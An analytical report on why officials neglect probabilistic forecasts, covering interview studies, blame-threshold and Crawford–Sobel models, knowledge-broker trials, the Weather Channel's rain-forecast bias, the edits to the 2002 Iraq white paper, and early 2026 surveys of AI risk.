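| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the tools, and no office has the job of running them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers don't see how to act on a probability |
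| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials don't know the tools' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust methods they can't follow |

The top row only partly supports Hanson, because it combines people who described an organisational gap with people who described fear of a bad record or loss of rank. Only the second group described agendas in Hanson's sense. In the first group, one interviewee complained about the lack of a clear owner, saying that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". That problem would stop even a tool everybody liked. In the second group, one interviewee thought middle managers would be apprehensive about numbers that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate", and another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's view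 the same weight as a senior one's.

The second row is also mixed. Some interviewees said that few major foreign policy choices depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. One said that the tools' designers had set out to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". These interviewees might have welcomed a forecast about a choice they faced, so poor translation would explain their complaint at least as well as agendas would.

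Many of those who cited lack of interest thought it would be fairly easy to overcome. They wanted a senior official to champion a tool by asking for its output and backing it with money or authority. If one important reader said "I need to see the crowdsource box", analysts would have a career reason to fill it in. Others preferred compulsion, and 60% supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. The history of Kent's scale favours compulsion, since the agencies adopted standard terms only after Congress acted. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

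The study can't show that a champion would have worked, because it has no successful platform to compare with the failed ones. The interviewees were also an unusual group, because the researchers found them mainly through forecasting projects and their own academic contacts, then asked some to suggest colleagues. The main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, which encourages people to propose remedies more than to explain what went wrong. A companion report by Ciocca and colleagues, also based on 25 interviews, found that most interviewees preferred percentages to words. On average, they gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. People this friendly to forecasting may overestimate how much their colleagues care about it.

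### What forecasts do besides predict

Hanson argues that accurate forecasts go unused because the people who pay for forecasts often care more about their other uses. In Cato Unbound, he describes academics who are rewarded for mastering difficult methods, whether or not their predictions come true, and audiences who gain prestige by associating with these academics. Managers also use forecasts to motivate people. A team works hardest when it thinks a deadline is achievable but at risk, so a manager may not want the team to hear that the true chance of meeting it is 5% or 95%.

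Experts have their own reasons to avoid numbers. At the panel that Harvard Kennedy School reported on, Tetlock said that when prominent forecasters state explicit probabilities, "the best they can do is tie". If they do no better than an unknown rival, they lose standing. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports that policy experts dismissed models by Laura Gilbert, formerly of the data science team at 10 Downing Street. Gilbert concluded that experts often decide based on personal confidence. The experts may sometimes have been right, if they knew something that the models left out.

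Hanson doubts that better forecasting methods would change much. He compares forecasting with punctuality, noting that people in some cultures kept arriving late long after they had reliable clocks, because nobody thought less of them for it. He wanted governments to legalise betting on disputed questions, and the public to think badly of anyone who argued loudly but refused to bet.

Betting has since grown enormously. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts monthly trading on the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, in the tens of billions of dollars, much of it on basketball players' statistics and short-term movements in the price of bitcoin. Some officials now cite the markets, but few face any embarrassment for declining to bet on their own policies. Hanson said that legal betting would also need a change in manners, so this doesn't refute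 him, but it suggests that manners are harder to change than the law.

### A threshold set by blame

Hanson's argument is easier to test when stated precisely. Suppose a health official must decide whether to buy vaccine against a flu strain that might spread. If she buys it and the strain dies out, critics will accuse her of wasting money. If she doesn't buy it and the strain spreads, they will accuse her of negligence. The blame she receives is F (for false alarm) in the first case and M (for missed disaster) in the second.

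If the probability of an epidemic is p, buying the vaccine brings her an expected blame of (1 − p)F, and waiting brings her pM. An official who cares only about blame buys the vaccine when (1 − p)F < pM, which means

p > F/(F + M)

Say that F is 4 and M is 6. Her threshold is then 4/10, or 40%.

| Forecast | Expected blame if she buys | Expected blame if she waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.6 | Wait |
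| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 | Wait |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Buy |

Now suppose that the cost-loss rule, applied to the public's costs and losses, favours buying above 5%. She should buy at 10%, and the case is much stronger at 30%. But a new forecast that raises the probability from 10% to 30% doesn't change her decision, because both figures are below her own threshold. She cares a good deal about whether the probability is 35% or 45%, so the forecaster would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't care about accuracy.

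Her threshold rises further if the epidemic would probably come after she leaves office. If that reduces M to 1, she waits until the probability exceeds 80%.

The formula also shows why she might not want a forecast in writing. If the strain spreads and journalists find a memo telling her it had a 30% chance, she will be blamed much more than if nobody had warned her. Suppose the memo raises M from 6 to 16. Her threshold falls to 4/20, or 20%, so she buys the vaccine at a forecast of 30%. The public is better off, but her expected blame has risen from 1.8 to 2.8, so she would have preferred not to receive the memo.

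A written forecast can also protect her. If the strain dies out, she can show critics the memo and say she followed expert advice, as the Texas coach did with his chart. Suppose this reduces F to 1 and leaves M at 6. Her threshold falls to about 14%, so she buys the vaccine. Her expected blame is then only 0.7, so she would ask for such a memo. A champion might protect her in the same way, because an official who acts on a forecast her minister requested shares the blame for a false alarm with the minister.

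Nobody has measured F and M for real officials, and real officials also care about preventing epidemics. But researchers could test the formula's prediction by randomly assigning similar officials a forecast of 10%, 30% or 50% and seeing where their decisions change. If officials follow their own thresholds, a clearer explanation of the 30% forecast won't help, but a rule that protects people who act on it might.

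### Questions nobody asked

Some people who sell forecasts think the forecasts themselves are to blame for going unused. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, wrote *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* in reply to the interview study. He suspects that forecasters find it convenient to blame bureaucrats. Leaders eager to run a tournament often ask him for advice, and he nearly always talks them out of it.

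Story's main explanation for why governments don't use tournament forecasts is that a tournament is a game, and its players want questions with clear answers, such as whether North Korea will test-launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. Leaders want to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Few questions suit both groups, and organisers have to favour the ones players like in order to keep them. A tournament also produces forecasts only on questions that somebody thought to ask, so it gives no warning of other dangers. Story puts the cost of a tournament at six figures or more.

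James Newport, the Swift Centre's director, says that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. Dominic Cummings, who advised Britain's prime minister early in the COVID-19 pandemic, said that some of the most useful material he received was explanation, not forecasts, according to a recollection by Story that the Institute for Progress quotes. An official who understands how a virus spreads can work out what closing schools might do, which she can't learn from a forecast of next month's cases.

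Both men have a stake in this argument. The Swift Centre sells briefings that combine forecasts with written reasoning, and Story admits that he is "talking my own book". But others who want more crowd forecasting accept part of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the US administration that took office in 2025, acknowledges that the early tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and check over ones that mattered for policy. It proposes that staff from bodies such as the National Security Council help write the questions.

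That remedy may run into the problem Hanson describes. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, compares several ways of using forecasts in foreign policy. The easiest is to offer them as optional reading, but officials might then pick the ones that support what they already believe. A more useful approach is to forecast how likely each policy option is to succeed, but Spokojny expects officials to resist this because it intrudes on their authority. A forecast that the secretary of state's plan has a 15% chance of working would be highly relevant, but very unwelcome because it threatens officials in a way that a forecast about North Korean missiles does not.

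### Britain and the Czech Republic

Britain seemed to have avoided the American failure with Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament its government launched in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate the likelihood of events such as China invading Taiwan by a particular date. By February 2023 the tournament had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), an American platform that had begun asking its own forecasters some of the same questions.

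Ciocca and colleagues held up Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. They cited the number and variety of its participants, but this doesn't show whether anyone used the forecasts. The government was still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to provide a ready-made platform. By 2026, however, Newport wrote that Britain had closed its internal forecasting market, despite its thousands of participants.

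Czech Priorities, a non-profit, worked with Metaculus to produce forecasts for 15 partners, most of them ministries and other public bodies. Its staff first asked each partner what it needed, then explained what a forecasting question looks like. About 100 people then spent three weeks on each topic, and the staff wrote a report and held a follow-up meeting. They sometimes drafted the e-mails that officials would use to pass on the results.

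One forecast by Czech Priorities had a clear effect. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely quoted estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' estimates to build scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and more than 430,000 people came. The scenarios were part of a joint study of how to integrate the refugees, which several ministries drew on when planning housing, education and jobs.

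Most topics were less urgent. When a forecast was generally useful, or supported a case the partner was already making, the incentive to use it was usually too weak to lead to action. The weak incentive to use even supportive forecasts conflicts with a simple version of Hanson's view, in which officials eagerly use whatever suits them. It also fits poorly with Story's view, since the questions had come from the users. The project found that it needed officials who were already curious and comfortable with probabilities. It did confirm Story's warning about players. Weekly participation fell from about 160 people to about 40 over the six-month tournament, probably because the tournament was long and many of its questions were complex or long-term.

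The refugee forecast can't show how ministries treat unwelcome news, because they had to house whoever arrived and a better estimate made that easier. The account also comes from the organisation that ran the project, and was written before the project ended.

### The argument over funding

In 2026 these disappointments led to a public dispute over whether donors should keep funding forecasting. Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to give where it will do the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on it. He compared forecasting to blockchain, another tool whose enthusiasts went looking for problems to solve. He argued that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and software.

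The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the institute's influence on governments and AI companies was confidential. He also thought that critics should compare its work with that of think tanks, whose effects are equally hard to trace. In the institute's one public example, its forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, to pay for harder ones. But Coefficient Giving had also commissioned research from the institute, so its use of the forecast as a sympathetic customer is little evidence of how a sceptical minister would respond.

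Confidentiality makes the dispute hard to settle because it hides both failures and successes. A researcher who works on a platform for forecasting social science results suggested finding out what share of an organisation's spending goes through teams that use forecasts, and then how much the forecasts change what those teams do. For example, if such teams controlled 5% of an agency's $1 billion budget and forecasts redirected a tenth of that 5%, the forecasts would have moved $5 million. This calculation would not show whether the money went to better uses.

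Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* gave Abramovitch's essay an honourable mention, though the judge disagreed with it and noted that Coefficient Giving had already closed its forecasting fund. The judge also conceded that effective altruists, despite their spending on forecasts, don't seem to make better decisions with them. This suggests that blame isn't the whole explanation, because charities face no elections and few hostile journalists, and many of their staff enjoy forecasting. If they rarely use forecasts either, irrelevant questions and old habits must explain part of the neglect.

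### Experiments with officials

The researcher who proposed tracing the money knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions, though one was being prepared. The closest substitutes are experiments that use research findings instead of forecasts. A finding about what a policy achieved elsewhere resembles a forecast because an official has to judge whether the policy will have the same effect at home.

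Some of these experiments show that officials do care about evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more than smaller ones, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

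The mayors' interest in larger studies suggests that they wanted more than prestige or support for their existing views. However, reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, so the evidence suited almost any mayor's agenda. The experiment didn't test whether a mayor would drop a favourite project after learning that it had failed elsewhere.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville came closer to testing that in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They showed people at development bank workshops the results of policy evaluations. Participants changed their minds more when a programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Hanson would predict this pattern, but the study concerns beliefs rather than decisions, and people outside government are prone to wishful thinking too.

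The third study points to habit. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities knew the results and had helped produce them, yet they adopted the changes in only 27% of cases. Adoption depended little on the strength of the evidence and most on whether the trial had altered a message the city was already sending. Cities adopted 67% of those changes but only 12% of the ones that required a new message. When a city already sends a letter every year, somebody has the job of sending it, and the improved version goes out next time.

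These results support a narrower claim than Hanson's. Officials value accurate information and act on it when it fits their existing work and doesn't threaten them. Even when they have no motive to ignore the evidence, they may not act on it if no one is responsible for doing so or the procedure is awkward. None of the studies tracked what officials did with a clear, relevant estimate they didn't want, so the hardest test of Hanson's claim has not been done.

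Some supporters of forecasting now try to fit it into existing routines. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasts to methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. The evidence from the American cities suggests that this is more likely to work than another separate platform, although a paragraph in a tax letter is much easier to change than an intelligence report.

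### When forecasts become cheap

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

Forecasting bots remove several of the obstacles that Story and Czech Priorities described. A bot can answer narrow questions that human forecasters may lose interest in, such as one about school places in one region. An official could ask it dozens of such questions for far less than the price of a tournament, and ask them again whenever the news changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects that users will also be able to supply confidential documents, which a crowd of volunteers could never see.

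But few of the American interviewees complained that the tools were hard to use. Making forecasts easier to produce doesn't create an office responsible for them or change who is blamed for a false alarm. Algorithmic forecasts may also add to distrust, since Ciocca and colleagues warn that people already regard algorithms as black boxes. An official can more easily dismiss a warning from a machine than one from a respected colleague.

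Cheap forecasts also make it easier to choose a convenient answer. Suppose an aide asks five slightly different questions about the flu strain and gets answers of 22%, 28%, 31%, 37% and 44%. He can show his boss the 22% if she wants to wait, or the 44% if she wants to buy the vaccine. Few people could afford to do this when each tournament cost six figures. An office could limit the problem by settling the wording of a question before anyone sees an answer, and by recording every question asked.

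On the other hand, officials will find it harder to avoid a forecast by not commissioning one. A journalist or an opposition legislator can ask a bot for the chance of an epidemic and publish the answer the same day. If the public comes to trust such forecasts, the official in the example will face the greater blame for a missed disaster even if nobody sent her the forecast. This is still speculation, and it depends on the change in social norms that Hanson was waiting for.

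Investors seem to expect more demand for help with decisions than for probabilities. In an essay that won first place in Manifund's forecasting category, Mohamed Elrashid compares two young AI companies. Simile, which simulates how people would respond to a business's choices, such as where to put products on shop shelves, raised $100 million in February 2026. Mantic, which sells briefings built around probabilities, had raised $4 million. The companies were at different stages, so the sums exaggerate the difference, and evidence from business may not apply to government. But Newport has heard something similar from people building AI forecasting tools, including some in government. They find that once the tool works, officials don't know what to ask it and want help choosing the question more than they want the number.

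## Whether an intermediary helps, and when one distorts the estimate

None of the evidence from sport, weather forecasting or intelligence compares similar organisations with and without an intermediary. Public health researchers in Canada ran a randomised trial that made this comparison, but their intermediaries conveyed research findings instead of probabilities.

### A trial in Canadian health departments

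For *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) invited all 141 of Canada's public health departments, and 108 agreed to take part. Every department had to plan programmes to help children keep a healthy weight, and the researchers had collected seven sound reviews of what works. They randomly assigned the departments to three groups of 36.

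The first group had access to a website with the reviews and short summaries of them. The second also received seven weekly emails, each linking to one review. The third had the website, the emails and a knowledge broker, who worked one on one with managers to help them find, judge and apply research. The broker contacted each department at least once a month, offered to visit it for a day or two, and ran regional workshops.

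Before and after the year-long programme, the researchers asked someone in each department to rate, from 1 to 7, how far research had figured in a recent decision. They also counted how many of 11 well-supported policies and practices each department was using. The figures below come from their statistical model.

| Group | Rating before | Change | Policies in use before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
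| Website only | 5.43 | +0.74 | 6.50 | −0.28 |
| Website and emails | 5.61 | +0.32 | 5.49 | +1.39 |
| Website, emails and broker | 5.45 | +0.65 | 6.53 | −0.47 |

Ratings rose in all three groups, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the second measure, the email group gained 1.67 policies relative to the website group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97), and the broker group gained nothing.

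The emails may have achieved less than this suggests. The email group started about one policy behind the others and finished only about 0.7 policies ahead of the website group, so some of its gain may have been catching up. The broker group received the same emails, so if the emails worked, the brokers must somehow have cancelled their effect. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that brokers spent much of their time teaching managers to use research, which may have slowed decisions, and that some departments may have reopened choices they had already made.

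Results also depended on how much a department said it valued research. Among departments that valued it less, those with a broker seemed to improve most, and those with only the emails improved slightly. Among departments that valued it highly, those with only the emails did well, and those with a broker may even have declined. Perhaps managers who already want evidence only need someone to send it, and others need someone to explain why it matters. Czech Priorities had the opposite experience with forecasts, which tended to be used only by officials who were already curious. The Canadian pattern comes from subgroups of a small trial, so it is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a rule for where to place brokers.

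The trial tested only a small amount of brokering. Each department got about eight working days of a broker's time in the year, including preparation, because one full-time broker served 30 English-speaking departments and a second, working one day a week, served six French-speaking ones. Sig Mejdal, by comparison, spent a summer on the team bus. About 30% of departments made little or no use of their broker. Staff turnover made the results even harder to interpret, because in 30% of departments a different person answered the second survey.

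Later research has not settled whether brokers help. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a systematic review, covered five randomised trials, and only the Canadian one found a significant difference between groups. Dobbins later placed an experienced broker in three health departments, but studied each department as a separate case, without a comparison group (Dobbins, Traynor and Greco, 2015, *Building capacity for evidence-informed decision making in Canadian public health*). *Testing Multiple Methods to Effectively Promote Use of a Knowledge Portal* reports that the evidence for brokers varies with the setting, and that brokering is harder in policy than in clinical practice. Organisations that act as brokers are even harder to judge, because there is little guidance on how to evaluate them, according to *Indicators to evaluate organisational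 knowledge brokers* (Scarlett, Forsberg and colleagues, 2020).

### When the adviser wants something different

The Canadian brokers and the managers they helped had similar goals. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of what happens when an adviser and a decision-maker have different goals.

Suppose a minister must decide what share of her country's substations to equip with backup controls. The right share for her, θ, depends on a threat that only her adviser understands. Before he speaks, she thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. He wants the share θ + b, where b is his bias. If she chooses y, her loss is (y − θ)² and his is (y − θ − b)². What he tells her affects his loss only through her choice, and she can't check whether it's true.

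If b is 0.2, he always wants 20 percentage points more than she does, perhaps because he would take the blame for a blackout but doesn't pay for the controls. If she believed his figures, he would say 70% when the right share was 50%. If she subtracted 20 points from whatever he said, he would add 40. So she has no reason to believe any exact figure he gives.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Say that he tells her only whether θ is "low", meaning below some cut-off a, or "high". She responds with the middle of the range, which is a/2 for "low" and (1 + a)/2 for "high". He will respect the cut-off only if, when θ is exactly a, he likes her two responses equally. His preferred share must then lie halfway between them:

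a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.2, the cut-off is 0.1. She equips 5% of the substations when he says "low" and 55% when he says "high". At the cut-off he wants her to equip 30%, which is 25 percentage points from either figure.

A range of width w adds w³/12 to her expected squared error, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. Without advice she would choose 50% and her expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so even a strongly biased adviser reduces it by about a quarter.

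He can't add a third message. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.8 here, and three such ranges won't fit between 0 and 1. If his bias were only 0.01, seven would fit, as many as there are phrases in the American intelligence scale. Vague advice may therefore come from a conflict of aims rather than from poor writing. A minister who pressed this adviser for an exact number would get one but learn nothing more from it.

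The adviser is worse off too. His expected loss is hers plus b², or about 0.101. If he could commit to telling the truth, it would be 0.04. Both would gain from an arrangement that conveyed more of his knowledge.

### What a neutral mediator can add

A neutral mediator is one such arrangement. The adviser reports privately to the mediator, who recommends a share to the minister, who is free to ignore it. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the best possible mediator reduces the minister's expected error to b(1 − b)/3 for biases up to one half. When b is 0.2, the error is 0.053, about 12% less than with direct advice.

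Under their method, the mediator in this example recommends 20% if the adviser reports a share below 20%. If he reports a higher share, the mediator chooses at random, recommending 60% with probability 15/16 and 20% with probability 1/16. The minister knows this rule but never sees the adviser's report.

When the decision-maker hears "20%", there is an 80% chance that the report was low, in which case the right share averages 10%. There is a 20% chance that it was high, in which case the right share averages 60%. Her best guess is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, so she follows the recommendation.

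The rule also leads the adviser to tell the truth over a wider range. Suppose the right share is 15%, so he wants 35%. Talking to the minister directly, he would say "high", because 55% is closer to what he wants than 5%. With the mediator, he reports truthfully, because that gets him 20%, which is closer than 60%. The minister is more generous when she hears "20%" because that figure is occasionally false, and this makes telling the truth worthwhile for him.

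The random step is essential because, as Goltsman and colleagues point out, a mediator who only relays or censors the adviser's messages does nothing the adviser couldn't have done himself. (The model assumes that the minister understands every message perfectly, so it leaves out the misunderstandings that translators usually deal with.) But the random step also means that when the right share is 90%, the minister has a one in sixteen chance of hearing "20%", which a civil servant would struggle to defend to an inquiry after a blackout.

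The gain from mediation depends on how far apart the two sides are. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives formulas for both kinds of advice, which produce these figures:

| Bias | Messages the adviser can use | Error with direct advice | Error with a neutral mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
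| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.50 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

If the bias is 0.125 or less, the minister doesn't need a mediator, because two rounds of direct conversation can do just as well. If the bias is 0.5 or more, no mediator can help her.

She could do much better by promising to accept any share the adviser chose up to 80%, which would lower her expected error to about 0.029. But she would have to keep that promise knowing that most of his choices were 20 points too high.

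Real mediators have aims of their own, which can make the rule fail. After a high report, the right share averages 60%, and a mediator who shared either the minister's aims or the adviser's bias would always recommend that figure. Such a mediator would never send the false "20%", so the minister would doubt that figure when she heard it, and the rule would no longer work.

A mediator whose bias is opposite to the adviser's can follow this rule. Someone who wants 20 points less than the minister would want 40% after a high report, which is halfway between the two recommendations, so he has no reason to break the rule. A thrifty finance official might therefore be a better mediator for an alarmed security adviser than the minister's loyal aide. However, this works only if the two biases balance and the minister knows both of them. A finance official who wanted 30 points less would recommend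 20% every time, and the minister would not learn when the adviser's report was high.

### Overstated chances of rain

A translator can also distort an estimate to please an audience, without caring what the audience decides. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, had a reason to overstate the chance of rain, because people forgive a forecast of rain on a day that stays dry but complain when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes a newspaper article in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, said "we'd probably be in trouble" if its rain forecasts had no bias.

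Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, measured the bias by comparing 14 months of probabilities from the company's website, starting in November 2004, with rainfall at 42 places across the United States. The site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day almost 5,000 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Forecasts between 40% and 90% for the next day or so were well calibrated.

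Besides the wish to please viewers, the company's editing software may be part of the explanation. Rose told Bickel and Kim that forecasters edited the computer's forecasts by changing the description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new words. The program seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as "dry" and nearly interchangeable, so a forecaster could leave 20% on the site when 5% was closer to the truth. The two explanations are compatible, because a company has little reason to fix software errors that don't bother its customers.

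The editing also helped. Forecasters rarely edited predictions more than six days ahead, and those were much worse calibrated than the edited ones. Bickel and Kim concluded that the forecasters added both skill and bias, so removing them would have eliminated the bias but lost the skill.

A builder who covers fresh concrete whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10% would have covered it on every day with a 20% forecast, although the real chance was below his threshold. If he had known the forecast record, he could have read "20%" as about 5%.

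### The caveats on Iraq's weapons

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons changed much more on its way to the public, and it later helped persuade Congress to set standards for intelligence reports. The US agencies produced a classified version and an unclassified "white paper" in October, as Congress prepared to vote on going to war. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports the committee's findings.

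The classified version began many of its judgments with "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper removed those words, so "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents became a plain statement that it had. "We assess" covers any probability above 50%, but without it the judgment appeared certain.

Officials told the committee that they had removed "we" for stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. If that is true, it shows how much damage a harmless-looking rule of style can do. But style can't explain the other changes. The white paper dropped the classified version's caveat that there was "little specific information" about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons. It also left out the US Air Force's view that Iraq's drones were not mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents, even though the Air Force was the agency primarily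 responsible for analysing such aircraft.

Someone also added the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to the white paper's sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons. When the committee asked the officials in charge who had added them, they didn't know. The committee's vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger.

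In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a draft of the white paper from July 2002, two months before Congress asked for the estimate, and interprets the paper as part of an effort to build public support for an invasion. Officials later merged the draft with declassified parts of the estimate. Readers therefore had reason to take the paper as the agencies' own view, whereas they could have allowed for the slant of one that openly argued for war.

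The estimate would still have been wrong if every caveat had been kept. Kerr (2004) reports in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* that the committee concluded the main judgments in the classified version already "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying evidence. An intermediary who conveyed that version faithfully would have passed on those errors, although readers would at least have seen how unsure the analysts were.

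### Advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished issue advocates from honest brokers in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate uses knowledge to narrow a decision-maker's choices, ideally to one. An honest broker tries to widen the choices, or at least to make clear what they are, and leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

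An advocate who believed the estimated 12% chance of a blackout would tell the minister to buy backup controls. An honest broker would set out several options, such as equipping only the largest substations, paying for faster repairs or doing nothing, with the cost of each and its likely effect on the damage. Pielke thinks a democracy needs both. An AI safety group that publishes a risk estimate alongside the bill it wants passed is openly an advocate. Pielke objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which someone claims only to be reporting the science while steering the decision.

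The Crawford–Sobel model gives some support to that objection. The minister could learn something from her biased adviser because she knew his bias was 0.2 and allowed for it. If she had wrongly thought he was neutral, she would have taken his figures at face value, and the share of substations she equipped would usually have been 20 points too high.

But nobody can present every option, and choosing which ones to list steers the decision. A broker who leaves out "do nothing" has partly acted as an advocate, perhaps without noticing. Pielke offers a partial answer, which is that a committee of people with different views can present the options better than one person can. A committee is slower, though, and may settle on a phrase that its members understand differently, as Sherman Kent's board did with "a serious possibility".

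Neutrality can also be the wrong response to an emergency. When a hurricane is a day away, a meteorologist who only lists the merits of staying and leaving may get people killed. The Weather Service recommends action then, and few people object, because almost everyone in the storm's path wants to survive. Brokering is easier to justify when people who accept the same probability still disagree about what to do, as they would about the substations. A translator may find it hard to tell which situation she is in, particularly if she feels strongly about the risk.

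The minister also can't observe whether the broker briefing her is trying to widen her choices, but she can insist on procedures that make distortion easier to catch.

### Checking the translator's work

The simplest safeguard is to publish the original number next to the translated version, along with the event and period it covers and the reasons for doubting it. Where the original is secret, as the Iraq estimate was, an independent reviewer with access to both versions could compare them before publication. The Senate committee compared them well, but it reported in 2004, after the invasion.

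A record of changes would show who altered each sentence and why. With one, officials could have said where the words about the US homeland came from. It would also allow a rough test for bias. If ten independent edits were each as likely to weaken a warning as to strengthen it, the chance that all ten would strengthen it would be about one in a thousand. The test works only if the edits are separate decisions, since a single instruction to delete "we" can change a dozen sentences. The drawback is that people who know others will read their edits may agree on them in conversation first.

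Weather researchers have measured whether intermediaries improve on a public forecast. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared two private companies with the National Weather Service, using almost 13 million rain forecasts from 734 weather stations over two years. Their skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of always forecasting the usual frequency of rain. For next-day forecasts in the cooler months, the Weather Service scored 47% and the Weather Channel, one of the two companies, scored 42%. In most cases the Weather Channel added no skill to what the public could already get from the government.

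The Weather Service had a small timing advantage in the western states, but its forecasts also did better in the Northeast, where the timing of the two sets matched. The Weather Channel's exaggeration may have shrunk by then. *TWC Southeast*, a table drawn from the same data, shows that rain followed 17% of the Channel's 20% forecasts in the south-eastern states. That figure combines forecasts made one to nine days ahead, so it doesn't show whether the same-day forecasts, which had been very inaccurate, improved.

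The comparison also showed that the Weather Service understated the chance of rain. Its next-day forecasts in the warmer months averaged 19%, but it rained 22% of the time. Part of the gap may come from its website, which usually left out probabilities of 10% or less. Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as zero, as they thought most readers would. An intermediary that leaves out small probabilities can therefore lower the estimate readers receive.

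Scoring forecasters doesn't always show who is best. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed Oklahoma City's main forecasters for about a year and found no clear winner. An agency that scores its translators should therefore choose the measure in advance, because otherwise each translator will pick the one that makes their own work look best.

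A translator who handles three serious warnings a year would retire before there were enough outcomes to score her by. An agency could instead test what her readers understood by asking the official after each briefing what probability they now gave the event, and over what period, then comparing the answers with the original estimate. Kent's conversation about Yugoslavia was an accidental version of this test. The test gives a result without waiting to see whether the event happens, but it can't show whether the estimate was right or the decision wise.

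## What AI risk estimates contain and how far they can be trusted

Most numerical estimates of AI risk come from surveys, in which people state probabilities, or from risk models, which break a harmful event into steps and put a number on each. Intermediaries need to know which kind of estimate they have, because the two kinds have different sources of error. People answering the same survey question may have different events in mind. A risk model's assumptions are explicit, but errors in them compound from step to step.

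### The 2026 surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them about once a month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026, when superforecasters and members of the public also took part.

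For one question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming that such an event would happen, the experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

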